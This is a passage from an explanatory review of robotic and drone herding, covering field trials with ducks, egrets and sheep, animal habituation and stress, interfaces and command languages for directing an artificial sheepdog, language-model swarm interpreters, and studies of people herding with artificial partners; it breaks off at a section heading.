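Long and colleagues describe an early example by Schultz, Grefenstette and Adams, who evolved a guide's decision rules in simulation over 250 generations. They then had one real robot guide another to a goal, and it succeeded in 67% of trials. That is a rather poor result, because with only one robot to guide, there was no flock to gather or keep together.

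In Pierson and Schwager's trial, three small wheeled robots guided a fourth to the goal despite errors in the system. Their mathematical proof also covers only one guided agent, but they would like drones to herd cattle on a large scale, replacing piloted helicopters, which have a significant casualty rate.

A few trials have used a larger number of guided robots. In one by Napolitano and colleagues, two robots herded five others. Auletta, Fiore and colleagues also used real robots to test their rules for gathering agents that wander at random and do not flock (*Herding stochastic autonomous agents via local control rules and online target selection*, 2022).

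Tuyls and colleagues used a person as the guide. Their robots foraged like honeybees, searching at random for food and signalling to passing robots where they had found it. An operator drove an extra robot by remote control, steering the others towards food and collecting lost ones. Long and colleagues report that the operator helped most when the task was complex. The trial supports having a person in the swarm, but it provides little evidence on whether a guide could do the same work without a human operator.

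### A robot sheepdog and twelve ducks

In the Robot Sheepdog Project, Vaughan and colleagues designed their guide using a simulated flock and then tested it on real ducks, which sheepdog trainers often use to begin training young dogs. They wanted to see whether rules that controlled the model would also control live animals, whose responses can't be programmed.

The robot, called Rover, had a top speed of about 4 metres per second, twice that of the ducks, and a soft bumper to protect them. A camera above the arena tracked the flock. The researchers found no fast, reliable way to follow each duck, so their software treated the flock as one blob and gave the robot only the position of its centre. The robot then moved according to

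r = K₁·|GF|·F̂ − K₂·Ĝ

Here r is the robot's movement, |GF| is the distance between the flock and the goal, F̂ is the direction from the robot to the flock, and Ĝ is the direction from the robot to the goal. K₁ and K₂ are constants.

The formula's first term pulls the robot towards the ducks, more strongly when they are far from the goal. The second pushes the robot away from the goal, so it moves round to the far side of the flock. The ducks retreat from the robot, towards the goal. As they get closer to it, the first term shrinks and the robot backs away, leaving them to settle. The formula has no separate rule for collecting strays.

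Vaughan and colleagues ran seven trials with the same flock of ducks. Each time, they chose a random point along the wall as the goal, gave the ducks three minutes to get used to the arena, and then switched on the robot for another three. While the robot was on, the flock's average distance from the goal was 1.67 metres, compared with 1.8 metres in nine simulated trials.

The robot sometimes drove the real ducks so fast that they overshot the goal and it had to fetch them back. Vaughan and colleagues say this made the average result worse with real ducks than in simulation, but the averages they report are slightly better for the real ducks. Adjusting K₁ stopped the overshooting, but the best value varied between flocks and from day to day.

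The ducks probably did not end up near the goal by chance, because the places where they settled before the robot started varied apparently at random. But the goal was always against a wall, which helped hold them there. When the researchers moved the goal into open space in simulation, the flock circled it without stopping. The robot also did not take the size of the flock into account, so it could not detect a split and back off.

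King, Portugal and colleagues (2023) write in *Biologically inspired herding of animal groups by robots* that researchers had tested most herding algorithms only in simulation, because wild animals are difficult to track and respond to in real time. They still cite the project as an exception.

### Turning birds away from an airspace

A guide that protects an airport has to turn birds away in time, but it doesn't have to take them to a particular place. Between 1990 and 2013, the US aviation regulator recorded 142,000 wildlife strikes at airports, 97% of them involving birds. *Robotic Herding of a Flock of Birds Using an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Paranjape, Chung and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for a single drone to push a flock sideways until the flock's course misses the protected zone.

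The drone calculates which positions around the flock would turn it most. It flies to several of these one after another, pushes briefly from each, and then calculates a new set. Constant pressure in one place would dent the flock and make the push less effective. It might also distress the nearest birds enough for them to break away.

Birds have to keep flying forward to stay in the air, so the drone needs to start early. Paranjape and colleagues estimate the minimum distance from the centre of the zone as

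D = R·cot θ·(1 + τ_f/τ_e)

R is the sideways distance the flock must move, and θ is the angle it turns while the drone pushes. The drone pushes from each position for time τ_e, then flies to the next for time τ_f, during which the flock returns to its old heading. If the flock must move 500 metres sideways and turns by 30 degrees, a drone that could push all the time would have to start about 870 metres away. A drone that spent half its time changing position would have to start about 1,730 metres away.

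The researchers then flew a drone near wild egrets returning to their nests at sunset in Daejeon, South Korea, while a second drone filmed from above. In one encounter, the drone approached from the side and stayed about 30 metres away. The egrets turned away from it, and their sideways speed rose from 2.5 to 7.5 metres per second. In another, the drone approached faster and came closer. The birds banked sharply and dived, but kept flying in almost the same direction.

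From these encounters, Paranjape and colleagues estimated that egrets react to a drone more than 20 metres away, and dive or make other sharp manoeuvres when it comes within about 10 metres. A drone that gets too close therefore loses control of the flock's direction, an effect that most shepherding models leave out.

Long and colleagues report that in later experiments the drone also deflected a faster flock of loons, which had formed three smaller groups. These trials show that a drone can turn wild birds, but not that the whole algorithm works, because the repeated pushes from a changing set of positions ran only in simulation, with a flock modelled on the experiments. King and colleagues list the study among those that used remote-controlled robots.

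Pilots have also herded larger animals. In Tanzania, elephants bunched up and fled when a drone came within about 50 metres, and pilots steered them by flying on either flank. In New Zealand, an operator used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to herd sheep by remote control. King and colleagues point out that such an operator can react only to what they see directly or through the robot's camera.

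### Sheep get used to a robot

The biggest problem in the field trials was that animals can stop being afraid of the robot. In *An Investigation of Predator Response in Robotic Herding of Sheep*, Evered, Burling and Trotter (2014) measured a flock's "flight distance", or how close a threat can come before the animals move away. They used SCRUPAL, a three-wheeled robot, with 30 sheep in a 2.5-hectare paddock. At first, the sheep retreated when the robot was 60 metres away. Long and colleagues report that after two more trials, it had to come within 10 metres.

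In the first trial, the robot could influence sheep within 60 metres, a circle with nearly half the area of that paddock. By the third, the radius had fallen to 10 metres and the area to a thirty-sixth of what it had been, so the robot would have had to rely on the other sheep to follow those close to it. Strömbom's simulated sheep react to the guide from 65 metres away, about as far as the real sheep did at first, but they still do so after thousands of steps.

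Biologists call this fading of a response habituation. It is a problem for any method that relies on fear, because planning a better path will not bring the fear back. A designer could make the robot more frightening, but that would put more stress on the animals, and they might get used to that too. A working dog presumably has an advantage because sheep have reason to believe it might bite.

The SCRUPAL experiment shows that a flight distance measured on the first day can be badly wrong soon afterwards. It tested one type of robot in a few trials, so it cannot show how quickly sheep in general get used to machines.

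### Drones that bark

In *Drone approach parameters leading to lower stress sheep flocking and movement*, Yaxley, Joiner and Abbass (2021) got the opposite result with a drone. They used twelve Dorper sheep in mixed flocks of three to seven, and fitted heart-rate monitors to three sheep in each flock. The drone started 200 metres away and approached at different speeds and heights, with or without sound from a speaker. It stopped as soon as the flock bunched and began to move off, or when it was 20 metres from the sheep.

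The researchers tested 18 combinations of settings three times each, making 54 runs over about ten days. In later rounds, the sheep moved off while the drone was further away, and their hearts beat more slowly:

| When the sheep began to move off | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the drone | 34 m | 44 m | 53 m |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 18 m | 23 m | 35 m |
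| Average heart rate, beats per minute | 162 | 144 | 142 |

The sheep seemed to get used to the drone without ignoring it. Yaxley and colleagues suggest that the sounds made the drone's approach more predictable and therefore less stressful. Runs ended with the drone stopping its approach once the sheep moved, so the sheep may also have learned that moving off early relieves the pressure.

The increase in distance was only borderline statistically significant, and the sheep's reactions became more varied. Because of the 20-metre limit, the experiment could not have recorded a flight distance of 10 metres, like the one SCRUPAL ended up with. Each run tested only how to start a flock moving with the drone, not how to take it to a destination.

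Sheep responded to the drone from farther away when it played sounds. They noticed it at an average of 51 metres with engine noise alone, and at a median of 82 metres when it also played a siren, barking, a motorbike or music. These sounds also increased the median distance at which sheep moved off from 33 to 45 metres. Barking worked particularly well. Sheep moved off at an average of 64 metres, compared with 36 for the siren, with only a slightly higher heart rate.

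Yaxley and colleagues recommend using the siren to alert the sheep and barking to start them moving. The statistical models they used to choose the best settings were not significant, so the recommendation needs more testing. Ten days is also probably too short to find out whether sheep would eventually ignore a recorded bark. In 2022, Li, Huang and colleagues followed up with a design for a network of barking drones to herd farm animals.

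King and colleagues report that bird flocks do not always react to a drone that looks nothing like a predator, but that their reactions to a remote-controlled robot shaped like a falcon stayed stable over time. A herding robot's appearance and sound may therefore matter as much as its path, although most herding algorithms represent it as a moving point.

### Are drones kinder than dogs?

Farmers have reasons to want an alternative to dogs and motorbikes, since dogs can bite sheep and cause them stress, and quad bike accidents kill farmers. In Yaxley and colleagues' experiment, the sheep's peak heart rates were lower with a drone than when a dog or motorbike brought them to the test paddock. But the comparison was unfair, because the drone only started the sheep moving, while the dog or motorbike had to bring them all the way to the paddock.

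UNSW Canberra's *Dogs and drones* (2021) announced trials at Holbrook, Australia, to directly compare the stress of mustering with a drone and with experienced sheepdogs. Air and Space Power Centre's *Dogs, drones and AI* later reported that Yaxley's team had completed trials comparing drones with dogs, and that, based on the results, drones would not yet replace the dogs.

*Building a Sky Shepherd for the Future of Agriculture* compared mustering by a purpose-built drone with mustering by a trained sheepdog and found that the drone did not significantly reduce physiological stress in Merino sheep. The paper still describes drones as a potential way to improve animal welfare on farms.

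### What simulations leave out

Simulations usually give the guide every animal's position, but Vaughan and colleagues needed a camera over the arena to get this information, and Paranjape and colleagues assumed that a working system would have live data from something like a bird-tracking radar. King and colleagues propose using two drones. One watches the animals from a distance and sends their positions to a ground station, which directs the other drone. The researchers expect the station to update both drones more than once a second, which should be fast enough for herding.

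Recognising the animals in the video is the hard part. King and colleagues think that existing software can probably track walking animals. Birds are harder to track because they are smaller and faster, can approach a drone from any direction, and may hide one another from the camera. Getting good data is even harder if the algorithm also needs their speed or heading.

These trials also took place on unusually simple ground. Rover's round arena had no corners, where a real flock can get stuck. To get ducks out of a corner, a robot has to go into it, preferably from one side so that they can leave by the other. A robot that only pushes from behind would not do this. Yaxley and colleagues left fences and trees for later experiments.

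Animals also differ more than the models usually allow. Sankey and colleagues used the robotic falcon to chase homing pigeons and found no sign of the "selfish herd" behaviour of King's sheep, although the pigeons turned away from the robot. King and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how each species responds before trying to herd it. Researchers would then compare several models of its behaviour with the recorded movements and use the best-supported one to design the guide. The guide may still need adjusting for a particular flock, since Rover needed different settings on different days.

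Herding wild animals can harm their welfare. Drone noise can make the animals vigilant or stressed, and may disturb other species nearby. A drone that keeps driving birds away from a fish farm might stop them from eating enough. King and colleagues want strict laws on which species people may target.

Some methods might depend less on fear. Bat-Erdene and Mandakh proposed a moving fence of robots that would surround livestock, take them to new pasture and then spread out to let them graze, but they did not test it, even in simulation. King and colleagues suggest attracting animals with food or leading them with robots that look like their own species. Strömbom's guide, which both leads and herds, could use such attraction but has so far guided only simulated agents.

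## How can a human direct the guide?

An operator herded sheep in New Zealand by steering a four-legged robot with a remote control. A shepherd gives a dog less detailed instructions, such as an order to circle the sheep, and the dog works out the path. An artificial sheepdog could be directed either way. Steering lets the handler position the guide precisely but takes constant attention. Short commands leave the handler free to watch the flock, provided the guide can carry them out sensibly. Engineers use the term "motion primitive" for a ready-made behaviour that the guide carries out by itself on command.

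### A joystick or four buttons

Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, compared the two in virtual reality. They asked 24 people, mostly from a university, to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. The agents followed Reynolds's three rules and fled from the guide more strongly as it came closer. Each agent that entered the pen scored a point and disappeared, so the participants did not have to keep it there.

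Participants steered the guide directly with a joystick, which set its direction and speed, or commanded it with buttons for flank left, flank right, drive and stop. The guide followed the last command until they chose another. Everyone used both interfaces, in an order that varied between participants. With each interface, they did a practice run with a double-sized pen, then two scored runs, one with a flock that stuck together and one with a looser flock. Each run lasted 90 seconds.

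| | Commands | Direct steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents penned, out of 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Average workload, on a 21-point scale | 9.66 | 11.87 |
| Participants who preferred it | 14 | 10 |

The workload figures come from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Workload fell much less than performance rose, probably because both interfaces had the same time limit and people using the commands still had to watch the flock and decide when to switch.

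Yadav and colleagues expected the commands to help most with the loose flock. Participants penned fewer agents from that flock whichever interface they used, but the commands' advantage was not significantly larger there (p = 0.133). The researchers still argue that the commands mattered most with the loose flock. Their statistics do not support this, though a study with 24 participants could have missed a modest difference.

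Ten people preferred the joystick even though the commands doubled the average score. One of them liked "to have control over the agent at all times". When asked for their ideal interface, 14 participants suggested combining the two, for example so that they could take over when the flock split. Another participant liked the commands but wanted a button to widen the guide's arcs, which sometimes passed too close to the flock.

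### From a button to a path

To carry out a command, the guide first works out the flock's outline. It uses the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the agents. The centre, C, is the average position of the outline's corners, and R is the distance from C to the furthest corner. "Drive" sends the guide to a point P behind the flock:

P = C − (R + d)·û

Here û is the direction from the centre to the pen, and d is a safety clearance. "Flank" uses a different point:

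P = C + (R + d_f)·r̂

Here r̂ is the direction from the centre to the guide, turned slightly to the left or right, and d_f is the clearance for flanking. The guide keeps recalculating this point, so it moves round the flock in an arc.

Suppose the furthest corner is 10 metres from the centre, both clearances are 5 metres and the pen is to the south. The driving point is then 15 metres north of the centre. A guide that starts in the east can flank round at that distance until it is north of the flock. The handler then presses "drive". This driving point moves back as the flock spreads out, whereas Strömbom's depends on the number of agents.

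These equations keep the guide's destination outside the flock, but not necessarily its path. If the handler presses "drive" while the guide is on the pen side, the guide may run straight through the agents unless its navigation software takes it around them. The handler still has to give the commands in a sensible order, as with a real dog.

A stray can also distort the calculation. If one agent on an eight-cornered outline moves 40 metres further out, the centre moves 5 metres towards it, whereas the average position of all 25 agents would move only 1.6 metres. R grows by 35 metres, so the driving point could end up too far back for the guide to push any agents. Yadav and colleagues dealt with this by leaving groups of one or two agents out of the calculation of the centre. But the interface has no command for fetching a stray, so the handler has to notice the stray and bring it back by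 flanking.

The commands saved the participants effort, but they also used the exact positions of the pen and every agent, which people with the joystick had to judge by eye. The study therefore shows that good commands combined with good information work better than a plain joystick, but not how much each contributed. The guide never worked alone in the study, so it is unclear how many of the 20 agents it would have penned without a person.

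### A person and a planner together

Lien and Pratt (2009) tested the guide alone in *Interactive Planning for Shepherd Motion*. They projected a simulated flock onto a screen, and people steered the guide by pointing a laser at where it should go, while a camera tracked the dot.

A planning program worked out a route around obstacles to the goal. It could move the guide automatically, or show the person a route for each group of agents and suggest positions for the guide. The person could ignore these suggestions, and the program then made a new plan from the flock's new position.

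With 15 agents, the planner alone took 105.0 seconds on average. Four people took 80.6 seconds without hints and 57.1 seconds with them. All four did the task without hints first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The hints worked best while the flock was in one group. When it split into several, the plan became hard for both people and the automatic guide to follow, and users soon learned to ignore it. Better algorithms developed over the next seventeen years might have improved the planner, but participants in the study by Yadav and colleagues also wanted to take over when the flock split.

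Lien and Pratt then tried different flock sizes in a second environment, always with the hints on. A person could use one laser pointer or two, each controlling one guide:

| Time in seconds | 5 agents | 15 agents | 20 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one guide | 176 | 265 | 358 | 778 |
| Person, two guides | 157 | 274 | 343 | 537 |
| Planner alone, one guide | 52 | 199 | over 1,200 | over 1,200 |
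| Planner alone, two guides | 60 | 290 | 650 | over 1,200 |

With five agents, the planner took less than a third of the time a person did. With 20 agents, the planner's single guide had not finished after 20 minutes, while a person directing one guide took six minutes. So human direction may be essential for hard jobs, though it may only slow the guide down on easy ones.

The order was reversed in a third environment, where two automatic guides moved 20 agents in 321 seconds and two laser pointers took 469. The guides had to stay close together to push the flock out of an enclosure, but the tracking software could not handle two dots that close, so the people had to break the flock into smaller groups. Such limits in the interface can cancel out the benefit of a human handler.

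### Agreeing on what a command means

A button for "drive" works because the programmer has already defined driving. A handler who wants to give a more detailed instruction, such as "bring them in by noon without upsetting them", needs the guide to understand "upsetting" roughly as the handler does. The guide also needs words to report what it is doing. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* argues that people and swarms cannot work together effectively if communication goes only one way.

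*Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) addresses this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related. People and programs can use the same definitions to reason about goals, roles and situations. The ontology covers teams of people and agents in general, and the paper applies it to shepherding.

An earlier ontology by Abbass and Hunjet, from the same research group, defines "seeking", for example, as steering towards something that stays still, and "pursuing" as steering towards something that moves. "Singling" is a tactic that combines several actions to separate one sheep from the flock. The dog seeks the sheep while it stands, pursues it when it runs, and follows at a distance as it nears the target area. A handler who orders "singling" therefore knows what to expect, and a program that detects these movements can label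 them with the same word.

Abbass and Hunjet work through a mission with five artificial dogs of two types. In simplified form, the order passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| The handler's intent | Bring all the sheep to the goal within 30 minutes, without stressing them |
| Sub-goals | Gather the sheep (20 minutes), drive them to the goal (7), then keep them there (3) |
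| Behaviours for gathering | Find the outlying sheep, choose a formation, take up positions, pursue |
| Movement | Weigh the attractions and repulsions for each dog and add them up into one direction |
| Report back | For example, that one dog is on its way to collect a stray |

The last three minutes of the plan also serve as a reserve if the first two stages run late. The reports can cover the sheep as well as the dogs. One example describes the sheep as eating but highly stressed because the dogs are standing nearby. A handler could respond by moving the dogs back.

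The order not to stress the sheep is the most difficult part to translate. The guide has to be able to measure stress and change its movement in response, perhaps by keeping farther from the flock. Abbass and Hunjet's architecture provides for these steps, but it is an untested design. The scenario in Onto4MAT illustrates how people could use the vocabulary but does not show that it helps them direct a swarm better. Hepworth (2023) took the idea further in *Context Awareness in Swarm Systems*, with an ontology-guided architecture that helps an artificial sheepdog recognise different kinds of agents and what they are doing.

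### A command language with three verbs

An ontology supplies meanings, but the handler and the guide also need a way to express them in sentences. In *JSwarm*, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) designed a language for this, based on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language from Australia's Northern Territory that has only three main verbs: "come", "go" and "do". A Jingulu speaker adds one of these to a root that carries the more specific meaning, so "looking" is roughly "see-do".

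JSwarm's three verbs suit shepherding because shepherding models consist mainly of attractions and repulsions. "Come" stands for attraction to something, "go" for repulsion from it, and "do" for no movement. A second verb gives the purpose, such as collecting or driving. Each sentence corresponds directly to a force in the model, so a program can translate unambiguously between the two.

JSwarm has separate sentence types for intentions, behaviours and states. A handler can state an intention and leave the guide to work out the behaviours. In the published example, a flock, F, has its centre at (50, 50), with a stray, A, at (20, 20). The dog's log begins like this:

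| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dog.Do.Herd.F | The dog's overall task is to herd the flock |
| Dog.Do.Collecting.A | The dog will first collect the stray |
| Dog.Come(x=15, y=15).Collecting.CP | The dog is going to the collecting point behind the stray |
| Dog.Come(x=50, y=50).Collecting.A | The dog is pushing the stray towards the flock's centre |

The first sentence could also be an order from the handler. The dog reports every five seconds, or whenever it changes its behaviour, and repeats a sentence as long as it stays true. Once the stray has joined the flock, the log changes to "Dog.Do.Driving.F".

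The rest of the log contains a mistake that shows why readable reports are useful. The driving point is at (75, 75), and the dog then drives the flock towards the goal at (100, 100). A dog at (75, 75) would be between the flock and the goal, and would push the flock the wrong way. A handler could spot this from two lines of the log, but probably not from a stream of force vectors.

Abbass and colleagues argue that direct translation also makes the system easier to check for safety. If the guide refuses every unethical request, and each permitted sentence translates exactly into movement, then the guide's movements should be acceptable too. But the translation determines only how the guide moves, not how the sheep respond, so a clear order to drive them can still send them over a cliff if they react unexpectedly.

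This example is the only demonstration of JSwarm so far. A colleague played the AI to help produce it, and it assumes that the dog knows exactly where every sheep is. The designers plan to test the language with people in a complex scenario, because people may see no need for explanations in a simple one.

### Language models as interpreters

JSwarm avoids ambiguity by making the handler learn a restricted language. A large language model instead lets handlers speak normally and translates their words into a form robots can use. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this for groups of drones or robots, generally without letting the model control every movement.

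*CommandSwarm* (2026) turns speech or text in several languages into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines which action a robot takes next. The system translates the order into English and checks it for safety. A language model then writes the plan from a list of permitted actions, and an ordinary program checks the plan before a simulator runs it. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a similar system that uses predefined actions and shows operators how it has understood their orders. In *UAVgent* (2026), a language model sets parameters for each drone, while conventional software controls the flying. The model adjusts the parameters as conditions change, and the person needs to step in only for major changes.

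Keeping the language model away from low-level control seems to help. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns spoken or written goals into coordinated drone missions. It reports a 94% success rate, about the same as expert manual control, compared with 11% for systems that used a language model directly.

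Their system also cut the average mission time by 64.2% compared with manual coding. A similar saving is unlikely in shepherding, where a handler with four buttons does not have to write code. The system's response to corrections is more relevant, since it successfully replanned in 97% of the cases that operators flagged when they reviewed the plans and gave brief feedback, such as telling the drones to avoid one area because of the weather. Ji and colleagues still consider human oversight indispensable when conditions change.

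Correcting the robots adds to the handler's workload. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tested a system with 18 volunteers. The system combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about order and timing, such as "search the building before returning". People can check the plan and follow its progress on a diagram. The volunteers were under less pressure when the robots completed a sequence of tasks unaided, and under more when a sequence failed and they had to go back to the language model. The handler's workload therefore depends on how often the system fails, as well as on how easy it is to talk to.

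Other systems have less evidence from users. *SwarmChat* (2025) lets people control a swarm through a chatbot, but it uses fixed rules to recognise what they want, so it may handle ambiguous requests less well. *SwarmChat* leaves large user studies to future work. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a mission for several drones and predicts how long the mission will take, so the operator can decide how many drones to send. Its 255 test missions were all simulations without human operators.

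All these systems direct robots that obey orders. There appears to be no published language-model interface for directing a guide that herds other agents. One could presumably be built on Yadav and colleagues' commands. The model would choose between flanking and driving, and would change the clearance when the handler asks the guide to be gentler. The participant who complained about tight arcs could then widen them.

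A language model might interpret orders too slowly for some tasks. A drone search can probably wait a few seconds, but the farm sheep that Early and colleagues observed broke away from the flock more than three times a minute. A separate "stop" button would be sensible.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a set of test environments for AI agents, includes a shepherding task that avoids this problem. The agent reads its task in words and controls one of two dogs, seeing only what is in front of it. It has 180 seconds to get four sheep into a pen, where they must stay for five seconds. But the clock stops while the agent thinks. The agent also takes the place of the dog, so the task does not test whether a language model can help a person direct one.

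### What the handler still has to watch

Some problems are hard for the guide to notice, such as those the "stop" command can cause. When Yadav and colleagues' guide stops, nearby agents keep moving away from it, so a handler who wants to calm the flock may first have to move the guide back. A real dog can lie down or turn its head away, but the simulated agents respond only to the guide's distance and direction.

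The handler also has to notice when a command has stopped working. A guide will keep driving the flock even if the gate is shut, and Strömbom's guide will wait beside a broken robot forever. The handler therefore needs to know whether the flock is getting closer to the goal. A report that the guide is "driving" does not help much, because it describes only the guide's behaviour.

One way to detect this is to set a deadline. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, recommends giving every goal a time limit and a clear test of whether the team has achieved it. In Abbass and Hunjet's example, the handler would know after 20 minutes that gathering had failed. The flock might need help much sooner, so checks over shorter periods would also be useful, such as an alarm if the flock has made no progress for a minute.

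One person can watch only a limited number of things. *UAV-SwarmAgent* summarises research that compares how long a robot can work unattended with how long its operator takes to deal with it. If a guide can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15, one handler could in principle look after about five guides. A guide that needs help every 15 seconds will occupy the handler completely. Better commands let the guide work alone for longer, but a restless flock can cancel that gain.

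### When the only guide fails

The Army article advises commanders to find the points where one agent's failure would stop others from doing their jobs. In a system with one guide, the guide is an obvious example. The consequences depend on how it fails.

If the guide leaves the field or gets too far from the flock, the repulsion disappears and nothing keeps the flock moving towards the goal. Strömbom's simulated agents go back to grazing. This is fairly harmless in a paddock, but not when the guide is keeping birds away from a runway.

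A guide that breaks down close to the flock still repels it. Strömbom's agents would retreat until they were more than 65 metres from it. If the guide broke down in a gateway, it would keep the whole flock out, and the handler could not tell the agents to ignore it.

Losing the radio link may be worse than the guide failing, because Yadav and colleagues' guide carries out its last command until it receives another. It would keep driving the flock, and nobody could stop it. A designer could program the guide to stop when it loses contact, but retreating first would probably be safer, since a guide that stops beside the flock still repels it.

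If a guide fails, the handler of a swarm that accepts commands could at least try to tell all the robots to stop. Shepherding is most useful for groups that cannot receive such an order, so its main backup is another guide. Lien and Pratt's users could control two guides with two laser pointers, and one participant in the virtual-reality study wanted several guides to round up separate groups. Neither experiment tested a guide failing partway through.

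Extra guides do not automatically make up for a broken one. In Lama and di Bernardo's model, each guide leaves alone any agent that is closer to another guide it can see. If a guide broke down, the others that could see it would still leave the agents nearest to it alone. The working guides need a way to detect the failure, or the handler has to tell them.

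## How do people and artificial agents herd together?

A person can also herd as one of the guides, alongside other people or machines. Nobody directs the guides from outside, so each has to adjust to what the others do. To study how people do this, psychologists had pairs of players herd simulated sheep in a game. They then described the players' movements with equations and used the equations to control artificial partners.

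### Two ways to keep sheep in a circle

In the original version, from *Herd those sheep* (Nalepka, Kallen and colleagues, 2017), two players stand on opposite sides of a large tabletop screen. Each moves a guide around the field with a handheld motion sensor. There are usually three to seven sheep, which flee from a guide that comes close and otherwise wander at random. They do not flock, so the herd drifts apart if the players do nothing.

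The players have to keep all the sheep inside a central circle, typically for 70% of a one-minute round. They have to do this several times to win the game.

Every pair began with a strategy the researchers call "search and recover". The players divide the field in half, and each goes after the sheep furthest from the circle on their own side. Lama and di Bernardo's artificial guides follow almost the same rule. The strategy works well with three sheep, but with more, some presumably escape while the players are fetching others. Many pairs with larger herds never found a solution in a session of 45 to 75 minutes.

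Other pairs discovered "coupled oscillatory containment". Once the sheep were in or near the circle, the players stopped chasing individual sheep. Each swept back and forth around their own half of the herd, which pushed the sheep inwards and held them in a clump. Pairs who did this kept the sheep contained almost perfectly. They still used search and recover to gather a scattered herd, then switched to sweeping when the sheep were close enough together.

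The two players usually moved in a shared rhythm, either in step or exactly opposite to each other. People who make rhythmic movements together tend to synchronise even without meaning to. According to a 2025 review by Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems*, both patterns contain the sheep equally well if the players sweep fast enough.

Players described the discovery as a sudden insight. Some said they had learned to ignore the sheep and concentrate on keeping a rhythm with their partner. Patil, Nalepka and colleagues (2020), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Complex Multiagent Activity*, suggest that search and recover itself can lead players to the discovery, because chasing whichever sheep is furthest out already makes a player move from side to side when the sheep are close together. The pair then only has to notice this movement and do it deliberately.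 It is still unclear why only some pairs notice.

### A model of the players

The researchers' model first chooses a sheep for each player, using the search-and-recover rule. It then moves the player as if a spring were pulling them to a point just beyond that sheep. For the player's angle around the centre of the circle, θ, a simplified version is

θ̈ = −b·θ̇ − k·(θ − θ_T)

Here θ̇ is how fast the angle is changing and θ̈ is its acceleration. θ_T is the angle of the chosen sheep, k is the stiffness of the spring, and b is the damping, which works like friction. A similar equation controls the player's distance from the centre.

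When b is positive, friction slows the player, who settles at the sheep's angle, as in search and recover. When b is negative, the friction term adds energy, and the player keeps swinging from side to side. The full model has further terms that limit the size of the swings and let the two players synchronise.

The model changes strategy by adjusting b, which moves towards

α·(r_T − r_Δ)

where r_T is the chosen sheep's distance from the centre, r_Δ is the distance within which the herd counts as gathered, and α is a positive constant. If the sheep is outside that distance, b becomes positive and the player goes to fetch it. If even the furthest sheep is inside, b becomes negative and the player starts to sweep. Strömbom's guide also changes its behaviour once the flock is compact, but it then drives the flock somewhere, whereas these players only have to hold it in place.

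The model has both strategies from the start, so it describes a pair that has already discovered sweeping. It does not explain how beginners discover it.

### When the players have to walk

*Task dynamics define the contextual emergence of human corralling behaviors* (Nalepka, Silva and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would find the same solution if they had to use their whole bodies. Pairs of students wore virtual-reality headsets and walked around a field of about 6 by 3.5 metres with seven sheep. They had to keep the sheep within 0.72 metres of the herd's average position for most of the last 45 seconds of a two-minute round, without letting any fall off the edge of the field. To pass, a pair had to do this eight times in 45 minutes.

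The researchers gave each pair slow, medium or fast sheep:

| Sheep's top speed | Pairs that passed, out of 13 | Average time taken by those pairs | Average turns around the herd per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m/s | 13 | 17 minutes | 6.0 |
| 0.20 m/s | 10 | 25 minutes | 7.6 |
| 0.28 m/s | 3 | 32 minutes | 13.2 |

Most pairs of people failed to control the fastest sheep, even though these sheep were less than half as fast as the herders. Being faster helps much less when the sheep do not stay together.

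The players who succeeded circled the herd on opposite sides instead of sweeping back and forth. They often paused or changed direction when the sheep were slow, but kept circling the same way for the whole round when the sheep were fast.

Reversing direction takes much more effort for a walking person than for a hand. To see whether this could explain the difference, the researchers simulated two guides that used only the chasing rule and the spring, without the terms that produce deliberate sweeping. Guides set to respond quickly ended up moving back and forth. On the larger field, this required a speed of about 2.7 metres per second, a running pace for a person. Slower guides reached the sheep late and pushed them at an angle, which set the herd spinning, and the guides followed it round.

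So the same simple rule can produce either pattern, depending on how quickly the guides can move. But the simulated guides only reacted to the sheep, which travelled 10.8 metres per round at their highest speed and 6.5 at their lowest. In the human pairs' successful rounds, fast sheep travelled hardly any further than slow ones (9.1 and 8.9 metres), which suggests that people had learned to circle on purpose. The comparison favours people, though, because it leaves out the rounds in which they lost control.

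### A partner that people mistook for a person

If the equations describe how a good player moves, a computer can use them to play. In *A bio-inspired artificial agent to complete a herding task with novices*, Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2016) put a computer-controlled partner that used them into a virtual version of the tabletop game. The beginners who played with it succeeded, and 12 of 18 believed it was a person in another room.

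Chance could explain this result. If all 18 players had guessed by tossing a coin, at least 12 would have said "person" about one time in eight. The result suggests that the players could not tell whether their partner was a person or a machine, which is what a good imitation should achieve, but they probably had little to judge by except the partner's movements. A machine that passes for a human in this game might not do so in a task where the partners have to talk.

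A larger study, *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), found that people paired with an artificial partner performed as well as pairs of people. The review by Nalepka and colleagues adds that beginners did about as well with the artificial partner as with a human expert. In this study, 63% mistook the artificial partner for another participant. The person and the machine also fell into the same shared rhythms as two people do.

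The artificial partner can also train people. In an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, described in the review, people who had trained with the artificial partner then played new herding games with each other. They did at least as well as people who had trained with a human expert, so such a partner could be useful when experts are scarce. The doctoral thesis *Collective decision making in multi-agent systems with applications to human-AI interaction* (bin Kamruddin, 2024) suggests using artificial partners to train people for search and rescue.

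### How a player chooses a path and a target

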